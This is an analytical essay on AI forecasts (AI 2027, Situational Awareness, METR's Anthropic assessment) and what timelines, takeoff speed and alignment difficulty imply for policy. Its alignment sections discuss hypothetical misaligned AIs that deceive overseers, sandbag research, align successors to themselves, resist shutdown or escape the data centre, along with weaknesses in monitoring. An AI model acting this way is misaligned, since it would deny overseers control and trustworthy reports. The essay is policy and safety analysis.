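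At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its April model with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full coding automation roughly three to five years later. The date moved mostly because the team changed how it modelled AI's contribution to AI research, and less because of new evidence. A policy that works only if the date is right to within three years shouldn't rely on either model.

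### Checking the story against events

The team also checked the date against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's first year with what had happened and found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75 per cent.

*AI 2027*'s predictions missed in both directions. It predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of fixing bugs in software, and the best model got 74.5. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The speedup that AI gives to AI research, which drives the scenario, was well behind the prediction. The team's estimate of that speedup for the end of 2025 was close to its original assumption for the start of the scenario, largely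 because it had lowered its estimate of the starting point.

At 65 per cent of the pace, progress from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, or from mid-2028 to mid-2030 after allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff. The longer text of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts automated coding in mid-2027 at a 75 per cent pace and in early 2028 at a 60 per cent pace. The choice of averaging method makes a difference of that size, since a simple average of individual predictions had already given 75 per cent in February. That difference is too small to affect the choice among the four policies.

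This grading is better evidence that 2027 was plausible than the original model was, because it checks the team's predictions against later events. But it covers technology and money much better than politics. *AI 2027* has the Chinese government bring its AI companies together in 2026, and by August the team thought this had not happened. A scenario can be nearly on schedule for software and still be wrong about how governments respond.

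### What the team advised as its dates moved

The team has forecast several different milestones, and some apparent changes in its forecasts come from switching between them. An automated coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI so good at research that the company would rather rely on its AIs alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. The team defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

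| Date | Milestone and forecast | What the team recommended then |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, median: Kokotajlo 2028, Lifland 2031 | No policy in the scenario; be prepared for AGI to come soon |
| November 2025 | AGI, median: Kokotajlo 2030, Lifland 2035 | The same |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, median: Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Nothing new with the forecast; the team was writing its next scenario |
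| August 2026 | Automated coder, median: Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 | A verified US–China agreement to delay superintelligence (*AI 2040: Plan A*, July), and domestic regulation |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: all forecasters expect it in 2027. AGI: 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028 | An industry-wide pause, or at least much slower development, followed by an international agreement |

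The forecasts in the first two rows are comparable. Kokotajlo's moved later by two years and Lifland's by four, but the advice did not change. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project listed the beliefs it had held throughout: that AGI and superintelligence might come soon, that people should prepare for this, and that nobody can confidently name the year.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, citing faster progress in coding and the rapid spread of AI coding tools. Their AGI medians also moved about a year and a half earlier.

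The November revision was larger than the table suggests. In August Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the earliest in the group, had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected one in 2027, mainly because METR estimated that AI was already speeding up progress at the AI company Anthropic. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several use the same estimates from METR or Anthropic, so they are not fully independent. Lifland and colleagues also warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would overturn the main conclusion.

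The most urgent advice came with the earliest date, but some of the change was only in urgency. The team wanted an international agreement both in July, when Lifland's median for automated coding was around 2030, and in November. The new part in November was a pause before the agreement. Under *Plan A*, governments would verify that both sides were slowing down. A pause that comes first has to begin without that verification, and it is open to Vance's objection that China would carry on while America stopped. The team accepted this weakness because it thought there was no time to reach an agreement first.

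This is a flawed experiment because other things besides the forecasts changed during those 19 months, and a team that spends months writing a detailed plan will have more to recommend at the end whatever it forecasts. Comparing colleagues at one moment is a better test. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for automated coding were more than two years apart, and Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance that it would take until after October 2070. They and Halstead still presented *Plan A* as the group's own work, so a difference of two years was not a crux for the three of them.

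The medians in the table also span only 2027 to 2035, so the table can't show what the team would recommend if it expected AGI in 2060, Lifland's rough median as recently as 2021. With AGI that far off, there would be no emergency to justify a pause or a crash programme, though research and better disclosure would still be worth having.

### What there is time to do

If AGI arrives between 2027 and 2035, the date affects policy mainly by determining what governments and companies can finish beforehand. It matters most for the negotiated slowdown, because each side needs a way to check that the other is not secretly training a more powerful model. Engineers have to design the verification tools, governments have to trust them, and someone has to install them in data centres. Legislatures also have to pass laws that bind the companies. A 2027 arrival leaves time for almost none of this, while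 a 2032 arrival might leave time for all of it. By 2032 there would also be a different American president, so people who want a treaty would have to persuade two administrations.

Ten extra years before AGI arrives might produce excellent tools for verifying a treaty, but they might also make compliance much harder to verify. Today an agreement could limit AI by counting chips, because a small number of companies, mostly outside China, make the best ones. If China makes more of its own chips, outsiders will find it harder to know how many it has, and the United States will be able to apply less pressure by withholding its own.

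The same trade-off affects the national project. If AGI arrives in 2027, Washington would not have time, starting at the end of 2026, to merge the labs, build a secure site and open up the two-year lead Aschenbrenner wanted. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s, there would be time for the construction, but China would also have five more years to build power stations and chip factories. Aschenbrenner's plan suits a fairly narrow range of dates, late enough to organise the project and early enough that America is still ahead when the project finishes.

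Lifland and colleagues expect that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China will probably be able to steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. The November forecast makes this threat more urgent, which strengthens the case for lab security. But nobody can secure a lab against a state in a few months, so the forecast also strengthens the case for a pause in training until the lab is secure.

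Transparency measures depend least on the arrival date, because they are useful whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2038. If it comes early, though, governments would have to rely on voluntary disclosure and existing powers while they wait for new laws. Transparency also helps governments estimate when AGI will arrive. The November forecast rested heavily on what one company chose to show outsiders about its own progress.

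A deliberate slowdown would also change the arrival date. Since August the team's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a successful treaty would make them look wrong. Harms reported that Kokotajlo was much less pessimistic about superintelligence built after 2030 than before it, and said he agreed. He argued that if later is safer, people should push hard to delay superintelligence, and should also put some effort into preparing for a world that has to deal with climate change and geopolitical instability without its help.

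Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the team had gone a little too far in November. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He argued that a plan is bad if it depends on having more time than 2027, or if it depends on everything happening in 2027 and has no fallback. *Plan A* alone risks the first fault, because the verified agreement could easily arrive after the AI. A pause alone risks the second, because if nothing dramatic has happened by 2028, the companies will want to start again, and without an agreement little will stop them.

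## What the speed of takeoff decides

Two ministers who both expect AI to automate coding in 2028 will still want different policies if one expects superintelligence in 2029 and the other in 2038. *AI 2027* puts about a year between automated coding and superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate of that gap later became about two years, with some probability that it lasts ten years or more.

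### How research speeds itself up

The one-year version depends on a feedback loop that Lifland explained on AXRP. AI takes over coding first, so researchers can start each experiment sooner. Then it takes over choosing and interpreting experiments and setting the direction of the research, skills he calls research taste. This research produces a better AI, which does the next round of research faster.

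The AI 2027 team measured the gain with a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI software research goes with AI's help than it would with the same people working alone from the same starting point. To estimate how long a stage would take, they guessed how many years OpenBrain's staff would need without their newest AI and divided by the multiplier. In an example Lifland gave from memory, people would need three years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, but the superhuman coder makes research five times faster, so the stage takes 3/5 of a year, or about seven months.

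The new AI raises the multiplier again. Suppose the following stage would take people ten years, and the multiplier is now 25 (both numbers are invented). That stage takes 10/25 of a year, or just under five months, which brings the total to 13 years of human research in one calendar year.

Lifland considered the estimates of human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard even to know how to ask an expert about them. For some stages, he roughly extrapolated from Kokotajlo's ideas.

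The words "from the same starting point" matter because ideas get harder to find. An AI that would make today's research ten times faster might achieve very little once researchers had found most of the good ideas. The team's first timelines model got this wrong by treating a doubled multiplier as doubled progress. The newer AI Futures Model uses two numbers instead. M is how many tenfold increases in research effort come from one tenfold gain in software efficiency, and β is how many tenfold increases in accumulated research the next tenfold gain requires. With a fixed stock of chips, the time needed for each tenfold gain changes by a factor of

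10^(β − M).

When AI does all the research, each gain takes half as long as the one before if M is 0.3 greater than β, so progress keeps accelerating, but twice as long if M is 0.3 smaller. Full automation is therefore not enough for a one-year takeoff. The team estimates β from the history of AI since the early 2010s. It estimates M partly by surveying people about how much better the best researchers are than average ones, and such a survey is unlikely to be accurate to within a few tenths.

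### One year, three years or ten

In the substitution test, the date of automated coding stays fixed and only the time from then to superintelligence changes. The assumptions in the table are a three-month lead, four months to retrain and test a faulty model, and four months between a lab's private use of a model and its release.

| | One year | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead, as a share of the whole path | 25% | 8% | 2.5% |
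| Chances to find a fault and retrain | 3 | 9 | 30 |
| Share of the path hidden from the public at any time | 33% | 11% | 3% |
| Elections to the US Congress | None or one | One or two | Five |

A three-month lead over a rival amounts to a quarter of the transition from automated coding to superintelligence if takeoff lasts one year, but only about one product release if it lasts ten. Other factors also affect whether a lead is decisive, but only the lead in the one-year takeoff looks like it could be.

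The number of retraining rounds matters because developers usually learn what is wrong with a model by using it. In *AI 2027*'s hopeful ending, OpenBrain has only a few months to rebuild its AI and, as Lifland told AXRP, can't be sure the repair has worked. The *AI 2027* team tried for a while to write a good ending for a world where two or three months were not enough to solve alignment, but gave up because it couldn't find geopolitical assumptions that seemed realistic.

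Calendar time would matter less if AI sped up safety research as much as other research. It may do so for experiments that run entirely on a computer. But in AI 2027 the AI doing the safety research is under suspicion, so people have to check its work, and they don't read any faster than before.

A government facing a one-year takeoff has to use the powers and staff it already has. With three years, it could pass a law and perhaps enforce it. With ten, it could create an agency, find out that the agency was doing the wrong things, and reform it.

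A short takeoff is also much easier to hide. In *AI 2027*, the public is often at least a few months behind what OpenBrain's models can do. Lifland thought a closer race between companies would narrow this gap, since each would want to release its best model sooner. Something similar has already happened at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, but scores from the company's unreleased models rule that out.

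Transparency measures make sense at all three speeds, but the rules would have to differ. With a ten-year takeoff, an annual audit would catch most of what matters. With a one-year takeoff, a company could go from automated coding to superintelligence between two audits, so it would have to report on unreleased models within days.

Lab security also matters whether takeoff is fast or slow. A lab needs its defences in place before a one-year takeoff begins. It could improve them during a ten-year takeoff, but foreign spies would have ten years to get in.

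The case for a national project depends much more on speed. Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive requires a very fast takeoff. If takeoff lasted ten years, the United States could compete with China as it does in fighter aircraft, through contracts and export controls, and the argument for merging the labs would have to rest on his worries about spies and chief executives. A one-year takeoff provides the strongest reason for the project but leaves no time to set it up, so it would have to exist already. Three years suits his plan best, because a moderate lead would still be worth having and the government could organise the project during takeoff.

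If takeoff lasts one year, both governments have to sign a slowdown treaty before the most convincing evidence exists. If it lasts three, they could watch the first year and negotiate in the second, provided that engineers had the verification tools ready. If it lasts ten, the slow pace of the technology would already provide much of the delay that the treaty was meant to provide. The treaty is in effect an attempt to turn a one-year takeoff into a ten-year one, so in RAND's terms it is a shaping action aimed at the assumption about takeoff speed.

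If takeoff lasts three years instead of one, the deadlines change more than the policies do. If it lasts ten, much of the case for a crash national project disappears and a treaty becomes less urgent. The disagreement that matters most for policy is therefore between people who expect takeoff to last a few years at most and people who expect it to last a decade or longer.

### The case that the world will slow AI down

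The best-known argument for the longer estimate is *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published twelve days after *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they expect AI to change a great deal. They later clarified in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

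They first argue that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Caution was often justified. For example, a tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

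The second argument is that AI has to learn some things from real-world feedback, which is slow to collect. The program AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, because a computer can simulate chess perfectly. Self-driving cars learn through a similar feedback loop, but developing them took more than two decades because developers could put more cars on the road only as fast as safety allowed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays wherever AI has to learn something that people don't already know. Testing a drug or an economic policy, for example, means experimenting on people, and societies limit how fast anyone may do that.

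In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are less confident about the pace of AI research than about the pace of deployment. They expect research to be automated gradually, and they suspect that much of the extra effort will be wasted because researchers crowd around popular ideas. But they don't think their case depends on this. They argue that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from deployment, so its effects would arrive slowly even if its methods improved arbitrarily fast.

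The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* answers that the pace of adoption depends on the boldest users, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to adopt a sepsis tool, but 76 per cent of doctors in one survey had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. The scenario needs only the labs, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. The labs face little regulation and already use their newest models.

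The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars took two decades because the AI of the time learned much less from each hour of feedback on the road than people do. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and the group sees no reason why future AI should learn more slowly than they do. It agrees that automation will be gradual, but argues that gradual change can still be very steep, like the face of Mount Everest.

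The reply is convincing about the labs. An AI company that automates its own research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or regulators, so slow adoption elsewhere can't stop the first part of the loop. The driving example is weaker. It shows that fast learning is possible, but a teenager starts lessons with 16 years' experience of the physical world, and nobody knows how soon AI will have an equivalent. And however little data an AI needs to learn, researchers would still have to wait two years to see whether a new drug damages the liver in that time.

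The two sides are partly talking about different takeoffs, one in AI's capabilities and the other in its effects outside the lab. Even *AI 2027* separates them, with an intelligence explosion in 2027 and an explosion of robots and factories in 2028. If the first took one year and the second took ten, labs would still need security and transparency on the faster timetable, because a dangerous model would exist and could be stolen long before it transformed the economy. Aschenbrenner's case for a national project depends on both takeoffs being fast. His Gulf War comparison is about weapons that an army has built, tested and learned to use, and a lead in designing weapons is worth much less if the factories take ten years.

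Nineteen months later, Narayanan and Kapoor's position had shifted slightly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation based on the view that AI is transformative but that people and institutions will limit how fast it changes society. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take AI's automation of AI research seriously enough to measure it themselves. They see a growing gap between the easily checked tasks used in most such measurements and open-ended tasks. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, which expert reviewers clearly rejected.

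Kapoor and colleagues give different policy advice from both scenarios. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available, so they rely less on keeping AI away from dangerous people and more on making society resilient to it. They also complain that some of the industry's harshest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle, and so consider only how to slow its development. In their view, a treaty would still provide time, but institutions would have to use that time to reform themselves. Reforms that take ten years would help little if takeoff lasted one year.

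### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence about the early part of the feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

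The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues combined this share with the doubling to get an AI-driven speedup of 1.7. A separate calculation gives about the same figure. If separate causes multiply together, AI's part of a doubling is 2^0.8, or 1.74, and starting from the measured 1.9 instead gives 1.67. The result depends on the 80 per cent, which METR called substantially uncertain. If AI were responsible for half the acceleration, the same calculation would give 1.4.

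A speedup of 1.7 put Anthropic five months ahead of the timeline in *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the team's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speedup that large by November. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, another AI forecaster, had expected a speedup of between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the speedup of individual researchers must be much larger than the speedup of overall progress. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Aschenbrenner's figures, in which chips and algorithms each contribute half an order of magnitude of progress a year, can illustrate her reasoning. To double the total from 1 to 2 while chips stay at 0.5, algorithms have to go from 0.5 to 1.5, three times as fast. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas.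 If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling research output without extra chips takes nine times (3²) as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as research goes faster, so Cotra settled on a speedup of roughly ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve times.

An independent but weaker check comes from Anthropic, whose staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), also of METR, calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

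Outsiders can't check METR's central judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to disclose the redactions. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, and that the findings may not carry over to messier work.

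They may not carry over fully. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks AI completes in their real research, and found that the task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long. This doesn't contradict METR, since an assistant that can only do short tasks may still double the speed of a lab that gives it thousands of them. But an AI that replaces the researchers has to do the long tasks too.

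Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to automated research. The research group Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration that seemed to come from models that reason step by step, which improved two to three times as fast as others. Reasoning models can't fully explain Anthropic's acceleration, because METR's baseline period already includes about a year of them, but METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

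### Whether chips set the limit

METR's finding covers a period when people still ran the research. Researchers saw "signs of life", but AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) treats the step from there to superintelligence as a separate matter. People who expect a long takeoff mostly think AI will have trouble getting data and experience outside AI research, so a measurement of AI research can't prove them wrong.

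Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's researchers simply had more chips for experiments. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but labs also use chips for experiments. If extra experiments explain part of the doubling, the feedback loop is weaker than it looks and depends on how fast the lab can buy hardware.

Under Cotra's assumptions, a shortage of chips means that each further speedup takes much more labour. Going from twice the old pace to four times means raising the contribution of algorithms to 3.5, seven times its original 0.5. That takes 49 times the original labour, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. AI might well supply that much labour. But Lifland told AXRP that in his team's model, even unlimited coding labour would speed up research only about 15 times, because researchers would still be waiting for experiments.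 The team therefore expects any very fast takeoff to come from research taste, which gets more out of each experiment.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026), the most careful recent treatment, examines the loop one link at a time. Tom Davidson, whose earlier work on takeoff influenced the AI Futures Model, concluded that better models add much more research labour than he had thought. He changed his mind only slightly about how far labour can replace chips. A roughly twofold speedup without a chip shortage refutes the strictest economists' view that a shortage would limit progress almost at once. It doesn't rule out a later shortage, which Davidson had always found more plausible. Some algorithms may also show their value only in very large training runs, which need more chips however clever the researchers are.

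METR's figures are as consistent with progress that can never exceed five times its old pace as with progress that has no speed limit. If people working without AI would need 20 years to get from automated coding to superintelligence, the fivefold limit means it would take at least four. That is long enough to negotiate, and probably too long for a three-month lead to be decisive.

METR looked for bottlenecks and saw none that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its chips between safety and making models more capable. A government deciding whether to prepare for a one-year or a ten-year takeoff would need to know how fast Anthropic's supply of chips for experiments has grown, and whether progress has grown faster. It would probably have to require the company to hand over those figures.

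## What the difficulty of alignment decides

Figures on Anthropic's chips would help a government estimate how long takeoff will last, but not whether the resulting superintelligence will do what its developers want. Situational Awareness argues that it probably will if someone careful is in charge and has time to spare, while AI 2027 argues that it probably won't if companies and countries are racing. This difference accounts for more of their disagreement over policy than the arrival date does.

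### One plan, two expectations

Aschenbrenner calls controlling superhuman AI "a solvable problem", though he warns that things could easily go wrong in a fast takeoff. He expects improved versions of today's methods to align the first automated researchers, which would be only somewhat smarter than humans. Those AIs would then do most of the work of aligning their successors.

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tries nearly the same plan. The scenario bases this plan on a 2023 proposal by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team when Aschenbrenner worked there. OpenBrain trains Agent-3 to follow a written specification of how it should behave. It uses weaker models to monitor Agent-3, then has Agent-3 help align its successor, Agent-4.

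The plan fails because of what the training rewards. Most of Agent-4's training teaches it to succeed at difficult tasks, and only a small part teaches honesty. Where researchers can't check the answers, the training rewards both honest claims and claims that only look honest. AI 2027 says that "being perfectly honest all the time wasn't what led to the highest scores". Agent-4 ends up with the goals of finishing tasks and advancing AI, and it treats the rest of its instructions as constraints, much as a profit-minded chief executive treats regulations.

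OpenBrain has trouble noticing any of this. Before its honesty training, Agent-3 sometimes invents data. Researchers catch it doing so less often as the training goes on, but that would happen whether it was becoming more honest or getting better at lying.

Aschenbrenner's example of a model that learns fraud because fraud sometimes makes money works in the same way, so he and Kokotajlo agree about how alignment can fail. They also agree that AI could do the research needed to solve it. In the race ending, Agent-4 solves its own alignment problem by making its successor loyal to itself. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked Lifland why this should be so easy for Agent-4 when people find alignment so hard. Lifland agreed that a problem hard for people is probably hard for AIs too. But Agent-4 holds back some capabilities research to give itself more time, and he guessed that it puts at least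 a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers would.

The crux is therefore whether the first AIs able to solve alignment will solve it for their developers, as Aschenbrenner expects, or for themselves, as Kokotajlo expects.

Neither side supports its answer with much of a model. When Filan asked how the team had decided that its AIs would be misaligned, Lifland said that this was "the median view of our team going in" and that such views are hard to change. He said he was generally confused about how likely alignment was to go well. The team published forecasts for timelines and takeoff, but for alignment it had only a supplement listing goals an AI might have. Aschenbrenner's optimism is also a judgement, based largely on his impression that a young field still had plenty of easy discoveries left.

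### Swapping the premise

Suppose Aschenbrenner kept his forecast of automated research by about 2027 but came to believe that a developer in a hurry will build something like Agent-4. The United States could still build superintelligence before China, but nobody would control it. The six-month pause he wants during the intelligence explosion would become the most important part of the national project, and if six months were too short, the project would fail no matter how far ahead of China it was.

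*Situational Awareness* argues against an early treaty on the grounds that either side could break out of it and win. That argument would also weaken if alignment were hard, because a country that breaks out with an AI it can't control wins nothing and so has much less reason to cheat.

Suppose Agent-4 had the goals OpenBrain intended. The committee would have no evidence of lying and no reason to give up its lead. The race ending would become an American victory with an obedient superintelligence, which is roughly what Aschenbrenner hopes for. Kokotajlo and colleagues would still worry about who gives the orders. In their hopeful ending, some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world once they expect the AI to obey, and a few executives could secretly train it to be loyal to them. Shared control and open rules would help here, and neither requires delaying superintelligence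 until 2040.

In both cases, the dates stay the same but the advice nearly reverses. However, Aschenbrenner would still doubt that a dictatorship would keep its promises, and Kokotajlo would still want to spread power.

A treaty also depends on what governments believe about alignment, which may differ from the truth. If China's government thinks alignment is easy, it will see a reason to cheat, even if an uncontrollable AI would destroy the country. Sharing evidence of the danger might not be enough. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the Chinese developer, DeepCent, knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same fault. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so the government orders a quick repair, which fails even though everyone in the room thought it would work.

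### Three months of repairs

In *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 in October 2027 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, so the copies have to message each other in English. Researchers then question separate copies about the same research, and the copies contradict one another. The contradictions convince the company's leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

Agent-4's replacement, Safer-1, speeds up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it reasons in English, so people can read its thoughts and would notice it plotting. By January 2028 the researchers have used it to develop a better training method and an aligned model, Safer-2. Superintelligence arrives in April, four months later than in the race ending.

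Even in the more pessimistic of the two texts, alignment takes about three months once people decide to work on it, and AIs do most of the work. In those three months, Agent-4 has to give itself away under questioning, and OpenBrain has to find a training method that works. OpenBrain also has to survive losing its lead, which it does because the US government merges the labs, leaving it with five times as much computing power as DeepCent.

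OpenBrain also has to be able to return to readable reasoning. Earlier in the story it abandoned English because written reasoning passes so little from one step to the next: each word or part of a word carries about 17 bits of information, while the model's internal state consists of thousands of numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that labs might automate AI research while their models still reason mostly in honest English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and they say their story would be "importantly different and more optimistic". A rule requiring labs to keep their models' reasoning readable would therefore be a useful transparency measure, though it would slow down any lab that obeyed it.

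The team failed to write a realistic good ending in which alignment takes longer to fix, so the hopeful ending works only for a fairly easy version of the problem. That failure doesn't prove such an ending is impossible, and it is evidence more about politics than about alignment. Even in the hopeful ending, AIs write most of the safety case for the final system, and the human researchers know they won't get a second attempt.

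Taken alone, this ending implies that a close vote and a few months' work are enough, and that a verified delay until 2040 is unnecessary. The case for the delay depends on endings that the scenario leaves out. The team has said it doesn't endorse many of the choices in either ending, although it thinks slowing down is better than racing.

Max Harms, writing for MIRI, called AI 2027's slowdown ending "an exercise in hope" with many wildly optimistic miracles. He added that the team hadn't meant it to be realistic and that he had written something similar himself. He thought such exercises were good as long as readers knew what they were reading.

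Some of Harms's objections are political. He doubted that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would see the need for a fundamentally different kind of mind, since leaders used to managing people would ask for better oversight instead. He expected that if one country stopped AI development, it would immediately fall behind. If the United States and China both stopped, people who wanted to go faster would take the models to a third country. He thought only a global moratorium was likely to work, and that it would be extremely hard to get.

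Harms also thought Agent-4 would have read *AI 2027*, so it would know that the committee might shut it down and would copy itself out of the data centre first. Lifland argued on AXRP that Agent-4 would do better to stay, because an escaped AI would have few chips and might get caught, whereas one that stays can win the trust of the company and then of the government. If Harms is right, the vote to slow down comes too late, because shutting Agent-4 down in the data centre would leave the escaped copy.

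His most serious objection is to how OpenBrain gets to Safer-2, which is by training many misaligned models, reading their thoughts to find the fault, and trying again. If researchers keep whichever model has the most innocent-looking thoughts, they may be selecting for thoughts that look innocent rather than for alignment. The method might still work, because picking the best of a few dozen models selects for such thoughts much less strongly than training directly against what the models think. But nobody knows how many attempts would be too many, and a team with only a few months has little chance to find out.

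### Goals, weapons and extinction

The policies depend on whether a powerful AI has goals that conflict with human control. Agent-4's goals are to keep doing research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Lifland recalled giving these goals a probability of only about 10 or 20 per cent. Harms thinks early AGIs will more likely have a messy mixture of desires left over from training. An AI with either set of goals would have a reason to resist shutdown, which would stop it from pursuing them. The recommendations are therefore the same in both cases.

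An AI that wanted only a high score on its current task, and cared about nothing afterwards, would cheat but would have little reason to plan a takeover. Developers might be able to control it with better tests and close monitoring, which would weaken the case for a long slowdown.

Something else could replace the biological weapons in the scenario and, to a large extent, the extinction too. When Lifland said that the outcome was overdetermined, he seems to have meant that the AIs would get their way, because in the same interview he put the chance that misaligned AI would kill everyone at less than 50 per cent. Many of his co-writers put it close to 50 per cent when they wrote the scenario. Lifland argued that keeping people alive would take very little effort for a superintelligence, which could move them all to Antarctica and might do so if it cared about them even slightly.

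A government would still have strong reasons to avoid a future in which AIs make all the decisions and people live on a reserve, so the four policies stand. Whether people would survive matters most to someone who has to weigh misaligned AI against a Chinese victory. If they probably would, a person who fears dictatorship most might accept more risk of losing control in order to win.

### Easy, slower or very hard

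The substitution test is more informative with three levels of difficulty than with two. The table assumes that AI automates research by about 2028, that takeoff lasts a year or two, and that the United States is some months ahead.

| | Ordinary training works | Alignment takes months to a few years of extra work | Alignment takes decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency measures | Useful, mainly for showing whom the AI obeys | Needed to show whether a repair has worked | Needed to check that others are keeping an agreement |
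| Lab security | Urgent, since a thief would get an obedient AI | Urgent, since a theft would use up the time for repairs | Useful, to stop others from developing stolen models further |
| National project | Strongest case | Works only if the lead is longer than the repairs | Arrives at an uncontrollable AI first |
| Negotiated slowdown | Weak case on safety grounds | Needed if the repairs take longer than the lead | The only one of the four that might be enough |

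Aschenbrenner's fear of dictators is most justified if alignment is easy, because a superintelligence would then obey whoever ran it, including an American president or chief executive. In *AI 2027*, the committee deals with this risk by letting every member see what the others ask the AI. If alignment is easy, a national project would need similar safeguards from the start, but Aschenbrenner's secrecy rules would make it hard for outsiders to check them.

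Both texts belong in the middle column. Aschenbrenner wants six months for safety, and OpenBrain takes about three. A national project with a comfortable lead could spend either amount of time and stay ahead, but it could not spend three years, which is longer than any lead considered in either text. So even within the middle column, the recommended policy can change depending on whether repairs would take longer than the lead.

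If alignment takes decades, even the AI Futures Project's plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, may be too short. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo, described it as allowing "a cautious decade spent solving alignment". If an agreement expired in 2040 with alignment unsolved, governments would face the same problem again, so the agreement would have to include a way to extend it. Harms thought the world would probably be safe if it got to 2050 without handing itself over to AI or suffering some other huge disaster.

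The traditional objection to a long pause is that researchers can't work on aligning advanced AI before it exists. Harms thought this might once have been true, but that today's models give alignment researchers plenty of useful work. This is a good answer for faults that today's models already have, but less convincing for faults that appear only when an AI is smarter than the people studying it.

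### What training produced in 2026

Nobody has measured how long alignment will take, but researchers can test whether current training gives models the goals developers intend, and they got some results in 2026.

A model that aims for what its developers want behaves the same as one that aims for approval from its grader (usually an automated program that scores its answers), as long as the grader rewards the right things. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to distinguish them. The team, from OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task that they could complete only by breaking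 an explicit promise.

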